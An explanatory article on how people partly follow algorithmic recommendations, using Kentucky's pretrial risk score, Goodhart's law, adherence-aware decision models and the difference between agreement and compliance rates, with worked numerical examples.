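# When people only partly follow an algorithm's recommendations: effects on outcomes and how to measure them

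## Proxy scores, recommendations and the people who decide

Partial compliance with an algorithm means that people receive recommendations from a scoring tool and follow only some of them. It arises wherever an organisation adopts a predictive tool but leaves the final decision to its staff. For example, judges see a defendant's risk level when they set bail, loan officers see a predicted chance of default, and therapists see a predicted chance of self-harm. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that people still make the final decision in most such settings. To work out how a tool affects outcomes, one therefore has to work out how it affects the people who use it.

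*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, found that most instruments in use rely on older actuarial statistics and that machine learning is rare. Many are essentially checklists with points, so a person can work through a single case by hand.

### One bail case

Kentucky used such a checklist from March 2011 to June 2013. The state's pretrial service built it by fitting a regression to its own court records, to predict "pretrial misconduct", meaning rearrest or failure to appear in court before the trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve questions and their points, which add up to at most 24.

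In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man in the autumn of 2011 for a low-grade felony theft while an earlier case against him is pending. The new charge adds no points to his score, but the pending case adds 7. He also moved to the area four months ago (2 points), has a misdemeanor conviction (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). A pretrial officer interviews him, calls his employer to confirm that he has a job, and adds up the points, which total 13. If nobody at his workplace had answered, the officer would have recorded his means of support as unverified and his score would have been 14.

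Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A state law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for anyone at high risk, so a one-point increase from 13 to 14 removed the recommendation for release.

The legislature was responding to a growing prison and jail population when it set the cutoff at 14, and it chose a cutoff that favoured more release. The statistics did not determine that number. About 90 percent of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that to match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. For the Public Safety Assessment, a similar tool used in more than 40 American counties, local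 officials make this choice. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for the tool's users, they must first write a "Release Conditions Matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Two neighbouring counties can therefore attach different recommendations to the same score.

Within a day of the booking, the officer telephones a judge and describes the man, the alleged theft and the risk level, "moderate", but doesn't give the score. The judge therefore can't tell whether the man has 6 points or 13. The decision takes a few minutes. If the judge wants money bail anyway, a reason as short as "flight risk" is enough. A decision that goes against the recommendation is called an override. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge overrode the recommendation in about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases.

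Suppose this judge follows the recommendation and releases the man, and five weeks later the police arrest him for drug possession. The court's data record a failure. If the judge had set bail the man could not pay, he would have waited in jail, and nobody would have learned whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Outcomes are visible only after some decisions, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. McKay notes that this also makes some of the judge's errors more visible than others, since a mistaken release may end up in the news while a mistaken detention goes undetected.

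*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. It notes that in the county's courts, the choice between a signature bond and cash bail does not determine whether the arrestee is released. An evaluator therefore needs a record of both the bail decision and whether the arrestee was released.

Five symbols cover the whole chain.

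| Symbol | Term | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| S | Proxy score | 13 points, which the judge hears as "moderate" |
| R | Recommendation | No money bail |
| D | Decision | No money bail |
| Y | Outcome | Rearrest or a missed hearing before trial |
| T | Target | Attendance at court and public safety, with the lowest bail that secures them |

Under the Kentucky rule, R is "no money bail" if S ≤ 13, and there is no R if S ≥ 14. The judge agrees when D = R and overrides when D ≠ R. The agreement rate is the share of recommendations for which D = R, whatever the judge's reason. Compliance is narrower because it covers only cases in which the judge would have decided differently without the recommendation.

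### The outcome and the target

No court has data for row T of the table. Under the law, bail should be the lowest amount that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Court files record arrests but not public safety, so the people who build these tools predict arrests.

An arrest usually follows an offence, but it also depends on where the police are. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Someone who lives there is more likely to be arrested in the next year, and a model that includes the address will predict this correctly. But it does not follow that the person is more likely to commit a crime. Records of missed hearings also depend partly on the authorities. Under the Public Safety Assessment's definition, an absence counts as a failure to appear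 only if the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step, so a lenient court will record fewer failures from the same conduct.

A score that predicts misconduct also leaves out how detention affects the defendant. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A judge who gives weight to the effects of detention has an aim that the score does not include, which economists call an omitted payoff.

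The usual accuracy figures do not measure these gaps. One common figure, the "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates people who go on to have the predicted outcome from people who do not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values between 0.64 and 0.73. These values compare S only with Y, so a tool could reach 1 and still be a poor guide to T.

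### Goodhart's law

A proxy may describe the world well enough until people start to act on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist who was chief adviser to the Bank of England, made this observation about monetary policy in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper the next year, lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. A pattern that has held in the statistics, he warned, "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it as a means of control. The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That sentence is from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, and McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her example was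 the upper-second-class degree, which tells an employer less about a student the more everyone expects to get one. (Her "target" is a number that people have to hit, which is nearly the reverse of T.)

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator who can observe only a measure of the goal and accepts whatever falls on the right side of a threshold. Kentucky's legislature was in much the same position.

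- Regressional: choosing by the proxy also chooses its errors. If a court ranks a thousand defendants by points and detains the top fifty, some of them will be there because an officer could not verify an address, and the group will turn out less dangerous than its scores suggest.
- Extremal: at extreme values, the proxy and the goal may no longer have their usual relationship. A wind gauge that reads low in a gale will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage.
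- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Someone who picks a site for its wind speed and then fills it with windmills will slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. In the well-known story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm it does depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. In their weak form of the law, pushing harder on the measure stops helping, while in the strong form it does damage. Long tails, meaning a few enormous errors among many small ones, make the strong form more likely. This gives evaluators a reason to look for the rare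 case that a tool gets badly wrong, rather than rely on its average error alone.

### A person between the score and the action

The regulator in these models acts on the measure every time, as does a machine in training. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default for AI systems under strong optimisation pressure. A bail judge exerts far less pressure. The proxy affects the defendant only when the judge follows it, and the judge does not choose at random when to do so.

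Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose that a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and that release is the wrong decision, judged by T, for 20 of them. Full compliance produces 20 mistakes. Now let the judge override 30 of the recommendations. If those 30 include all 20 of the bad ones, only 10 mistakes remain, namely the 10 people whom the judge should have released. If the overrides fall at random, the judge will on average catch 6 of the bad recommendations and overturn 24 good ones, for 38 mistakes. If all 30 fall on good recommendations, the total is 50. The agreement rate is 70 percent in every version. (The sum treats a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad, which few courts would accept.)

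Which version is closest to a real courtroom depends on why judges override recommendations. They may know things that are missing from the record, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, two examples that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. They also react to a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue, which are of little or no use in judging risk. They may also care about deterrence or retribution, which a prediction of rearrest doesn't cover. Habit also plays a part. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias, which leads people to follow erroneous recommendations, and the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject sound ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), a study of sentencing, found that judges deviated from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other objectives.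 An analysis of the score alone will therefore not predict what happens once a court adopts it.

### Where distortion enters

Goodhart's law is a general reason to worry about proxy scores. In a system with a human decision-maker, the problem can arise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Decision-makers may follow the proxy in cases where it departs from the target. The judge is told that a man from the heavily policed neighbourhood is "high risk", cannot tell how much of the score reflects patrols, and sets money bail. Predicting the proxy more accurately can make this worse. In simulations by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a complex model predicted arrests better than a simple one but, under some conditions, predicted crime less well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in hospitals, where a widely used enrolment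 algorithm took patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. Researchers who checked it against more direct measures of need found large racial disparities. A decision-maker who spots such an error can correct it by overriding the recommendation.

Even a perfectly accurate score may also change what people aim for. A judge starts out trying to get defendants back to court without harm to anyone, but a recommendation gives the judge someone to share the blame with if things go wrong. Kentucky's judges could already learn the risk levels before the 2011 law, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Yet Albright estimates that it raised the use of lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff, a shift in the direction the legislature wanted. She interprets this as a change in the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. A harsh recommendation could likewise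 make judges less lenient, because a judge who releases someone against advice is more exposed to blame than one who had no advice.

Finally, the agreement rate can become a goal in its own right. A manager who has paid for a tool sees staff override it half the time, concludes that they are ignoring it, and asks for 90 percent agreement. Staff can comply by giving way in doubtful cases, including the ones where their own knowledge was most useful. They can also influence the inputs. An officer who thinks the invented defendant belongs in jail can simply not call the defendant's employer. The defendant's score then becomes 14, the recommendation disappears, and the judge can set money bail without an override being recorded. The incentive resembles the one in the cobra bounty story, which Manheim and Garrabrant themselves call "supposed". This route is so far only an argument from incentives,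 so it deserves less confidence than the other two.

Most of the empirical studies never mention Goodhart. They write of "label bias" or "biased labels" when Y is a poor measure of T, "omitted payoffs" when the decision-maker wants something that the score leaves out, and "discretion" when D departs from R. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) groups the measurement problems under the name "target variable bias". In its notation, Y is the observed proxy and Y* is the unobserved target, which is T here. It also reports that only a small fraction of experiments on people working with algorithms examine anything related to this bias. Researchers usually grade human decisions against whatever label the dataset contains, so a judge who overrides the score to serve T better can be graded as wrong.

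## How partial compliance changes outcomes

Compared with full compliance, partial compliance changes results only through the overrides. Let V(a) stand for the value of what follows when the decision-maker takes action a in a case, judged by the target, with higher numbers better. If E means the average over all cases, then

E[V(D)] = E[V(R)] + E[V(D) − V(R)]

The first term on the right is the full-compliance counterfactual, the average result if staff had followed every recommendation. The second term is the gain or loss from deviations. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses a fuller version of this equation that also covers cases where the tool gives no recommendation.

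The identity holds by arithmetic, whatever people's motives are. When staff agree with the tool, D = R and the difference is zero, so the second term equals the override rate multiplied by the average gain per override. An evaluator can work out the override rate from the agreement rate, but not the average gain per override, or even whether that gain is positive or negative.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time. The overrides cut profitability by 5.8 percent on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. This was probably because the tool had little sales history for those products, so the merchants' own knowledge was more useful.

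Laboratory results are mostly discouraging. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) in which people assisted by an algorithm did better than both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) later found in a meta-analysis that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

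A tool that falls short of its full-compliance result can still be better than no tool. That comparison starts from the decisions people make without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also write the total as the value of those decisions plus the effect of every decision that a recommendation changes. Only compliance in the narrow sense enters this sum.

### One hundred recommendations

In the earlier bail arithmetic, 30 overrides led to between 10 and 50 mistakes, depending on which recommendations they reversed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) works through ten cases, which the table below scales up to a hundred. A tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 70 are right. The staff override 30 of the 100 by taking the opposite action.

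| Which recommendations the staff override | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 30, all of them wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 30 at random (on average) | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| 30, all of them right | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The agreement rate is 70 percent in each of the last three rows, but the deviations change the number of right decisions by +30, −12 and −30. The random row describes staff who cannot tell good advice from bad. They follow 70 percent of the 70 right recommendations and override 30 percent of the 30 wrong ones, so they make 49 + 9 = 58 right decisions, 12 fewer than if they had followed every recommendation.

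Overriding wrong advice adds a right decision and overriding right advice removes one, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Someone who overrides this tool at random will be right in 30 percent of overrides, because 30 percent of its advice is wrong. With a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, the same person would be right in only 10 percent. Staff therefore need much better judgement to improve on a good tool than on a mediocre one.

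A manager who demands more agreement might get the staff to override only 10 of the 100 recommendations. By the same arithmetic, the worst possible result then rises from 40 to 60, and the result of overriding at random rises from 58 to 66. The best possible result falls from 100 to 80, because at least 20 pieces of wrong advice now go through. Demanding more agreement therefore improves results when staff can't tell good advice from bad, and does the most damage when they can. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by taking advice too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to tell which advice to take.

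Schoeffer and colleagues prove that staff must do worse than full compliance if their agreement rate is below 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases in which the tool is right. For the tool in the table, that limit is 40 percent. The median Kentucky judge overrode about two-thirds of the recommendations for release, an agreement rate of about one-third. If more than two-thirds of those recommendations were right, the judge must have made more mistakes than full compliance would have, because most of the overrides went against correct advice. The share that were right is unknown, since no court has data on T.

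Like the bail arithmetic, these counts weight all mistakes equally. A few overrides that each prevent a death can outweigh dozens of needless ones, so the identity uses value rather than a count of right answers.

### When one decision leads to the next

The decision in one case in the table does not affect the other cases, but when a doctor treats a chronic illness, today's prescription affects the patient's condition at the next visit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse such linked decisions with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action brings an immediate reward and influences which situation comes next.

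They call each situation a state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The decision-maker has a baseline policy, which is current practice, and the tool has a recommended policy. At each step the decision-maker takes the recommended action with probability q and otherwise falls back on habit:

policy in use = q × recommended policy + (1 − q) × current practice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this blend a mixture policy and q the adherence level. q is closer to compliance than to the agreement rate, because it affects decisions only where the advice differs from the person's habit. Where the two are the same, the decision matches the recommendation at any q, and nobody can tell from the records whether the person was following the advice.

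When decisions don't affect one another, following the advice half the time gives an outcome halfway between current practice and full compliance, according to the formula. When each decision affects the next, the outcome can be better or worse than both.

Their example has five states. Everyone starts in state 1, moves to state 2 or 3, and then moves to state 4 or 5 and stays there. State 2 gives a one-time reward of 0.1. State 4 gives a reward of 1 in every period, and state 5 gives no reward in the first version of the example. Current practice follows the route 1→3→4. The tool recommends 1→2→4, which also ends in state 4 but adds the 0.1 from state 2.

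Each policy also contains an instruction for the state it normally avoids, and here both instructions are bad. Following habit in state 2 leads to state 5, and so does following the tool's advice in state 3.

With a discount factor of 0.5, each period of delay halves the value of a payment. State 4, reached after two steps, is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, and the payment in state 2 is worth 0.05. The person makes two choices, so there are four possible paths. The last column is for a second version of the example, in which state 5 pays 2 per period.

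| First choice | Second choice | Probability | Path | Return if state 5 pays 0 | Return if state 5 pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Advice | q² | 1→2→4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Advice | Habit | q(1 − q) | 1→2→5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Habit | Advice | (1 − q)q | 1→3→5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Habit | Habit | (1 − q)² | 1→3→4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Weighting the first version's returns by their probabilities gives an average return of 0.5 + q(q − 0.95). The average is 0.50 with no adherence and 0.55 with full adherence. At 50 percent adherence, it drops to 0.275, because each path then has a probability of one quarter and two of the four lead to state 5. At 90 percent, it is 0.455, still below current practice. The tool improves on current practice only if adherence exceeds 95 percent.

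Part of the loss occurs because the advice leads people into a state they handle badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest thinking of this state, state 2, as a newly introduced treatment that the practitioner isn't used to prescribing. For example, a doctor might start a patient on a new drug because the tool recommends it, then set the dose at the next visit by habit, as if the patient were still taking the old one. That habit did no harm before the doctor used the tool, because none of the doctor's patients took the new drug.

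The tool's own advice for state 3 does about as much damage. Nobody would reach state 3 under full compliance, so a developer who tests the tool on that assumption would not notice the bad advice. If the tool recommended state 4 instead, the return at one-half adherence would be 0.40 rather than 0.275, and the break-even point would fall from 95 to 90 percent. The bad advice for state 3 therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the loss against current practice at one-half adherence. The rest would remain even if the tool's advice were right in every state.

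### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that recommending the best policy for full compliance can leave people worse off than current practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the decision problem. This is true at every adherence level strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Entering state 5 by mistake then loses a very long series of rewards, while the gain from following the advice throughout remains about 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, current practice returns about 98. At 99 percent adherence, the tool lowers that return by about 1.8, many times what it would add at 100 percent.

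However, "arbitrarily large" refers to the absolute size of the loss. In this example, the loss never exceeds half the return from current practice, and at 90 percent adherence it stays below a fifth. The theorem also allows a different problem for each adherence level, so it shows that such losses can occur but not how often.

Their simulations show losses of a more ordinary size. In one, operators decide when to repair a machine that wears out. Losses are measured against the best advice for people with the given adherence level, not against current practice. If the operators' habit is never to repair, advice designed for full compliance loses up to 13.3 percent of the achievable return. If they already repair the machine once it breaks down, the largest loss is about 4 percent. In a simplified treatment problem, the tool recommends a low drug dose for patients in good health and a high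 dose for sicker ones. The loss reaches 6.5 percent when the doctors' habit is always to give a low dose, about 1 percent when it is a medium dose and almost nothing when it is a high dose. The same advice, followed equally often, can therefore lose very little in one clinic and much more in another, depending on what the doctors do when they ignore it.

These results all come from proofs and simulated problems. The field studies that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite confirm that people override recommendations and that this can cost money, but they don't test whether following only part of a sequence of recommendations is worse than following none of it.

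### When partial adherence beats both policies

Changing only the reward in state 5 reverses the result. Suppose that reward is 2 in every period, which makes state 5 the best place to end up. People who follow either policy throughout never get there. Current practice's choice in state 2 would lead to state 5, but people who always follow current practice never reach state 2. The same is true of the tool's recommendation in state 3. People who switch between the two policies will sometimes reach state 5.

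At adherence level q, the return is now 0.55 + (1 − q)(q − 0.05). At one-half adherence it is 0.775, compared with 0.50 for current practice and 0.55 for full compliance. Any adherence level above 5 percent and below 100 percent gives a higher return than either.

The person in this example knows nothing that the tool doesn't and switches between policies at random, so the example is not a model of expert judgement. The gain arises only because each policy happens to compensate for the other's mistake. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that if either policy were optimal for the problem, no mixture could improve on it.

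### Taking adherence into account

Developers usually look for the policy that would give the best results if everyone followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose recommending the policy that gives the best results when people follow it only some of the time and otherwise keep to current practice. They call this method adherence-aware optimisation.

The calculation treats every recommendation as a gamble: with probability q the person does what the tool recommends, and with probability 1 − q the person does the usual thing. Once the rewards and transitions include that gamble, standard methods for Markov decision processes can solve the problem. In the first version of the example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the calculation works backwards from the end:

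- Being in state 4 is worth 2, the sum of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on.
- Being in state 3 is worth half of that, or 1, since both habit and sensible advice lead to state 4.
- Being in state 2 is worth 0.1 + q. The person collects 0.1 and then reaches state 4 only by following the advice.

The tool should therefore recommend state 2 only if 0.1 + q is at least 1, which requires adherence of at least 90 percent. Below that level, it should recommend continuing current practice.

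In the model, advice chosen this way never does worse than current practice, because recommending current practice is always an option. Higher adherence also never lowers the return if the developer adjusts the advice to match. But if the recommendations stay fixed, raising adherence can lower the return. In the five-state example, the return falls from 0.415 to 0.275 when adherence rises from 10 to 50 percent.

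Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, extend the model so that adherence can vary with the state and the recommended action, and the tool can withhold advice that would make little difference. They too find that higher adherence cannot reduce the best achievable return. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a developer who knows only the range of possible adherence levels can get the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest.

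For decisions that don't affect one another, such as those for a queue of unrelated patients, the best advice is the same at every adherence level, and partial adherence only reduces its benefit. An organisation considering redesigning its advice to fit its users should therefore first check whether one decision affects the next.

### Whether deviations are random

The mixture formula assumes that people deviate from the advice at random. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet argue that this is reasonable because the algorithm has no information about why people deviate, so it cannot distinguish their deviations from random ones. They also prove that the advice that is best under this assumption is also best when people deviate in the most damaging way possible, as long as adherence never falls below q. The formula is therefore a sensible basis for designing cautious advice.

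Assuming that deviations are random is a weaker basis for predicting results. Deviations can look random to a developer and still be closely related to outcomes, because the decision-maker has information that the developer lacks. In the hundred-case example, the assumption amounts to choosing the row with 58 right decisions before looking at any data, but staff with useful private information could make up to 100 right decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess include such information in their model. For example, a hiring manager may learn in conversation that an applicant is interested in an area where the company plans to expand. The model also allows for the manager preferring to hire friends.

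Field studies that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review have found both informed and self-serving deviations. At Alibaba, an algorithm recommended a box size for each order but did not account for some goods folding or compressing. Warehouse workers could see this and packed some orders in smaller boxes than recommended. They also switched to larger boxes, possibly to save effort. An average over all the overrides would combine both kinds.

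People with better information do not necessarily use it in the right cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. It is therefore not safe to assume by default that people deviate from recommendations at random, or that their deviations are expert corrections.

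The coin-toss assumption also means that the person decides afresh at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that half of the doctors always follow the tool and the other half never do. Adherence is still 50 percent overall, but each patient gets one consistent plan. In the first version of the five-state example, the average return becomes 0.525, halfway between 0.50 and 0.55, and the loss disappears because it came entirely from switching partway through. For a chain of decisions, an evaluator therefore needs to know whether the overrides are spread across every patient's care or come from particular doctors who ignore the tool altogether.

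Adherence may also depend on the advice itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect doctors to accept a small change of dose more readily than a drastic one, and expect trust in a tool to rise or fall with experience. They offer an extension that accounts for the size of the change, but think that fully modeling how trust changes is probably intractable.

McLaughlin and Spiess argue more broadly that people respond to a recommendation in light of the whole rule that produces it. A manager who knows that a tool recommends hiring nearly everyone will give "hire" less weight than if the tool recommended only a few applicants. A new cutoff therefore changes both terms of the identity. If a company makes its tool more accurate and adds the expected improvement to last year's results, it assumes that managers will override the tool as they did before.

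## Counting the gap between recommendations and decisions

The models above take the adherence level q as given, but an organisation has to estimate it. Its records may show only how often decisions match recommendations, and that figure can be high even if nobody looks at the recommendations.

Pennsylvania's criminal courts have used the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument since July 2020. It scores defendants from 0 to 18 before sentencing, but judges do not see the score. If the score is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information". This is a recommendation to find out more about the defendant, usually by ordering a pre-sentence investigation report. For scores in between, the box reads "NA".

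For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

The judges already had settled habits. Some order a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never. If a judge who always orders a report receives 40 "Additional Information" recommendations in trial cases in a year, the agreement rate for those cases will be 100 percent, even if the judge never looks at the box. A colleague who almost never orders reports and also ignores the box will have an agreement rate near zero, although neither judge has used the tool.

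These are self-reports from 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached, and people can be influenced without noticing. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool probably know more about it than most judges do. The state sentencing commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

### Agreement and compliance

Suppose that staff would agree with a tool's recommendation in 75 of 100 cases without seeing it, and that they agree in 80 after seeing it. In the first 75 cases there was nothing for the advice to change. It could have moved a decision towards the recommendation only in the other 25. If nobody moved away from the advice, it changed 5 of those 25 decisions, so compliance is 20 percent, not 80. In general:

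compliance rate = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice)

Economists use the same ratio to study how news and advertising affect voters, and call it the persuasion rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines it as the share of people who act after receiving a message, among those who would not have acted without it. This excludes people such as Fox News viewers who would have voted Republican anyway.

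The same five changed decisions can also be used to calculate a second rate. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish the forward rate, which is the ratio above, from the backward rate, which is the share of people taking the action who did so because of the message.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the advice raise agreement? | 80 − 75 | 5 points |
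| What share of the movable decisions did it change? (forward rate) | 5 / 25 | 20% |
| What share of the final agreements did it cause? (backward rate) | 5 / 80 | 6.25% |

A small rise in agreement can mean that staff already agreed with most recommendations, or that they seldom changed their decisions when they would otherwise have disagreed. If agreement had risen from 95 to 96 percent, compliance would be 20 percent, because agreement would have risen by one point out of a possible five. That tool mostly recommends what staff would have done anyway, so making it more persuasive could add at most another four points.

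The 5 is a net figure. If 3 decisions moved away from the advice, 8 must have moved towards it, and compliance was 32 percent (8 of the 25 movable decisions). At the extreme, all 25 moved towards the advice and 20 others moved away. So the two agreement rates alone are consistent with any compliance rate from 20 to 100 percent. Jun and Lee show that without the "no backlash" assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound on compliance.

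To find the 75, an evaluator can look at similar cases that staff decided without the score, which the next section covers, or ask each person for a provisional decision before showing the advice. Asking first is now standard in laboratories. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 recorded a first decision. Researchers can then calculate a "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, alongside the "agreement fraction". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person takes the tool's recommendation when their own was different, and leaves it undefined where the two agree.

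Agreement with an algorithm can be much higher than compliance with it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), eight veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings per X-ray. The radiologists recorded a provisional diagnosis for every finding, saw an AI tool's answer and could then revise their own. Their final diagnoses matched the tool's in 89 percent of cases, but they changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and adopted the tool's answer in about 5 percent of the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

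### Response types

The formula for compliance depends on an assumption borrowed from medical trials. Some patients do not take the treatment assigned to them, so statisticians classify patients by what they would do under each assignment. McLaughlin and Spiess apply the same idea to recommendations. The example below uses a bail judge, and "act" means release without money bail.

| Response type | Tool recommends release | No recommendation | Tool recommends money bail |
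|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | Release | Release | Release |
| Never act | Money bail | Money bail | Money bail |
| Comply | Release | Either | Money bail |
| Defy | Money bail | Either | Release |

McLaughlin and Spiess group the first two rows as "ignore". They also allow for a fifth type, "change", in which any recommendation makes the person reverse their own decision.

Under the monotonicity assumption, a recommendation can move a decision only towards the recommended action. Advice to release may change a decision from money bail to release, but never the reverse. This rules out "defy" and "change", so a person either takes the recommended action or does what they would have done without a recommendation.

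A type describes a person in a particular case, so the same judge may comply in a shoplifting case and insist on money bail in a domestic violence case. Nobody can observe the type directly because each case shows only one column of the table. If the tool recommends release and the judge releases the defendant, the judge may have complied or ignored the recommendation. An override is less ambiguous because, under monotonicity, a judge who sets money bail against advice to release would have set it whatever the tool recommended.

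McLaughlin and Spiess argue that defiance makes sense mainly when the tool is bad, for example if it recommends weak job applicants, or when the person has a reason to work against it. The radiologists' revisions provide a rough check. Of the 70, 65 moved towards the tool's answer and 5 moved away, so ignoring those 5 would barely change the estimate of compliance. Staff who resent a tool might defy it more often, and an evaluator could not detect this from agreement rates alone.

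### What to record

Each decision needs its own entry, made at the time.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The score, and the form in which the person saw it | A judge who hears "moderate" cannot respond to the difference between 6 and 13 points |
| The recommendation, the cutoff and the version of the tool | Any of these can change the override rate |
| "No recommendation", as an entry of its own | These cases belong in neither the agreements nor the overrides |
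| Whether and when the person opened the advice | Staff cannot comply with advice that they have not seen |
| The provisional decision, where possible | It separates compliance from prior agreement |
| The final decision, its time and who made it | The times show whether the advice came first |
| The reason for an override | It may point to information that the tool lacks |

Recording whether staff opened the advice matters because unread advice makes the tool look less persuasive than it is. Jun and Lee discuss a study that gave people free newspaper subscriptions but couldn't observe who read the paper, in which case the persuasion formula gives only a lower bound. In the example of 100 cases, suppose that staff opened the advice in only half of them and that those cases were otherwise like the rest. The five changes then came from 12 or 13 movable cases, so compliance among people who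 saw the advice was about 40 percent. The manager's main problem would be getting staff to open it. But a record of opening doesn't show whether people noticed the recommendation. Several Pennsylvania judges had never noticed it, although it was on the sentencing form they received.

Asking for a provisional decision also affects measured compliance. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, a second group of 11 radiologists saw the tool's answers from the start. They agreed with the tool in 91 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the group that had to make a provisional decision first. When the tool flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start accepted the finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who decided first. People seem reluctant to reopen a diagnosis they have finished. Compliance measured after a provisional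 decision may therefore be lower than compliance in ordinary work, although the size of the difference is uncertain with only 19 radiologists.

The extra step did not add time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. A reasonable compromise is to ask for provisional decisions in a random sample of cases. Comparing final agreement in that sample with final agreement in the other cases will show how much asking changes behaviour.

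Requiring staff to explain only their overrides creates a similar problem, because it makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. Asking them to explain a random sample of agreements too would reduce that difference and provide some evidence about why people follow the advice.

### Splitting the rates

A single agreement rate can hide opposite patterns, so an evaluator should calculate the rate separately for each direction of advice, each score band and each person.

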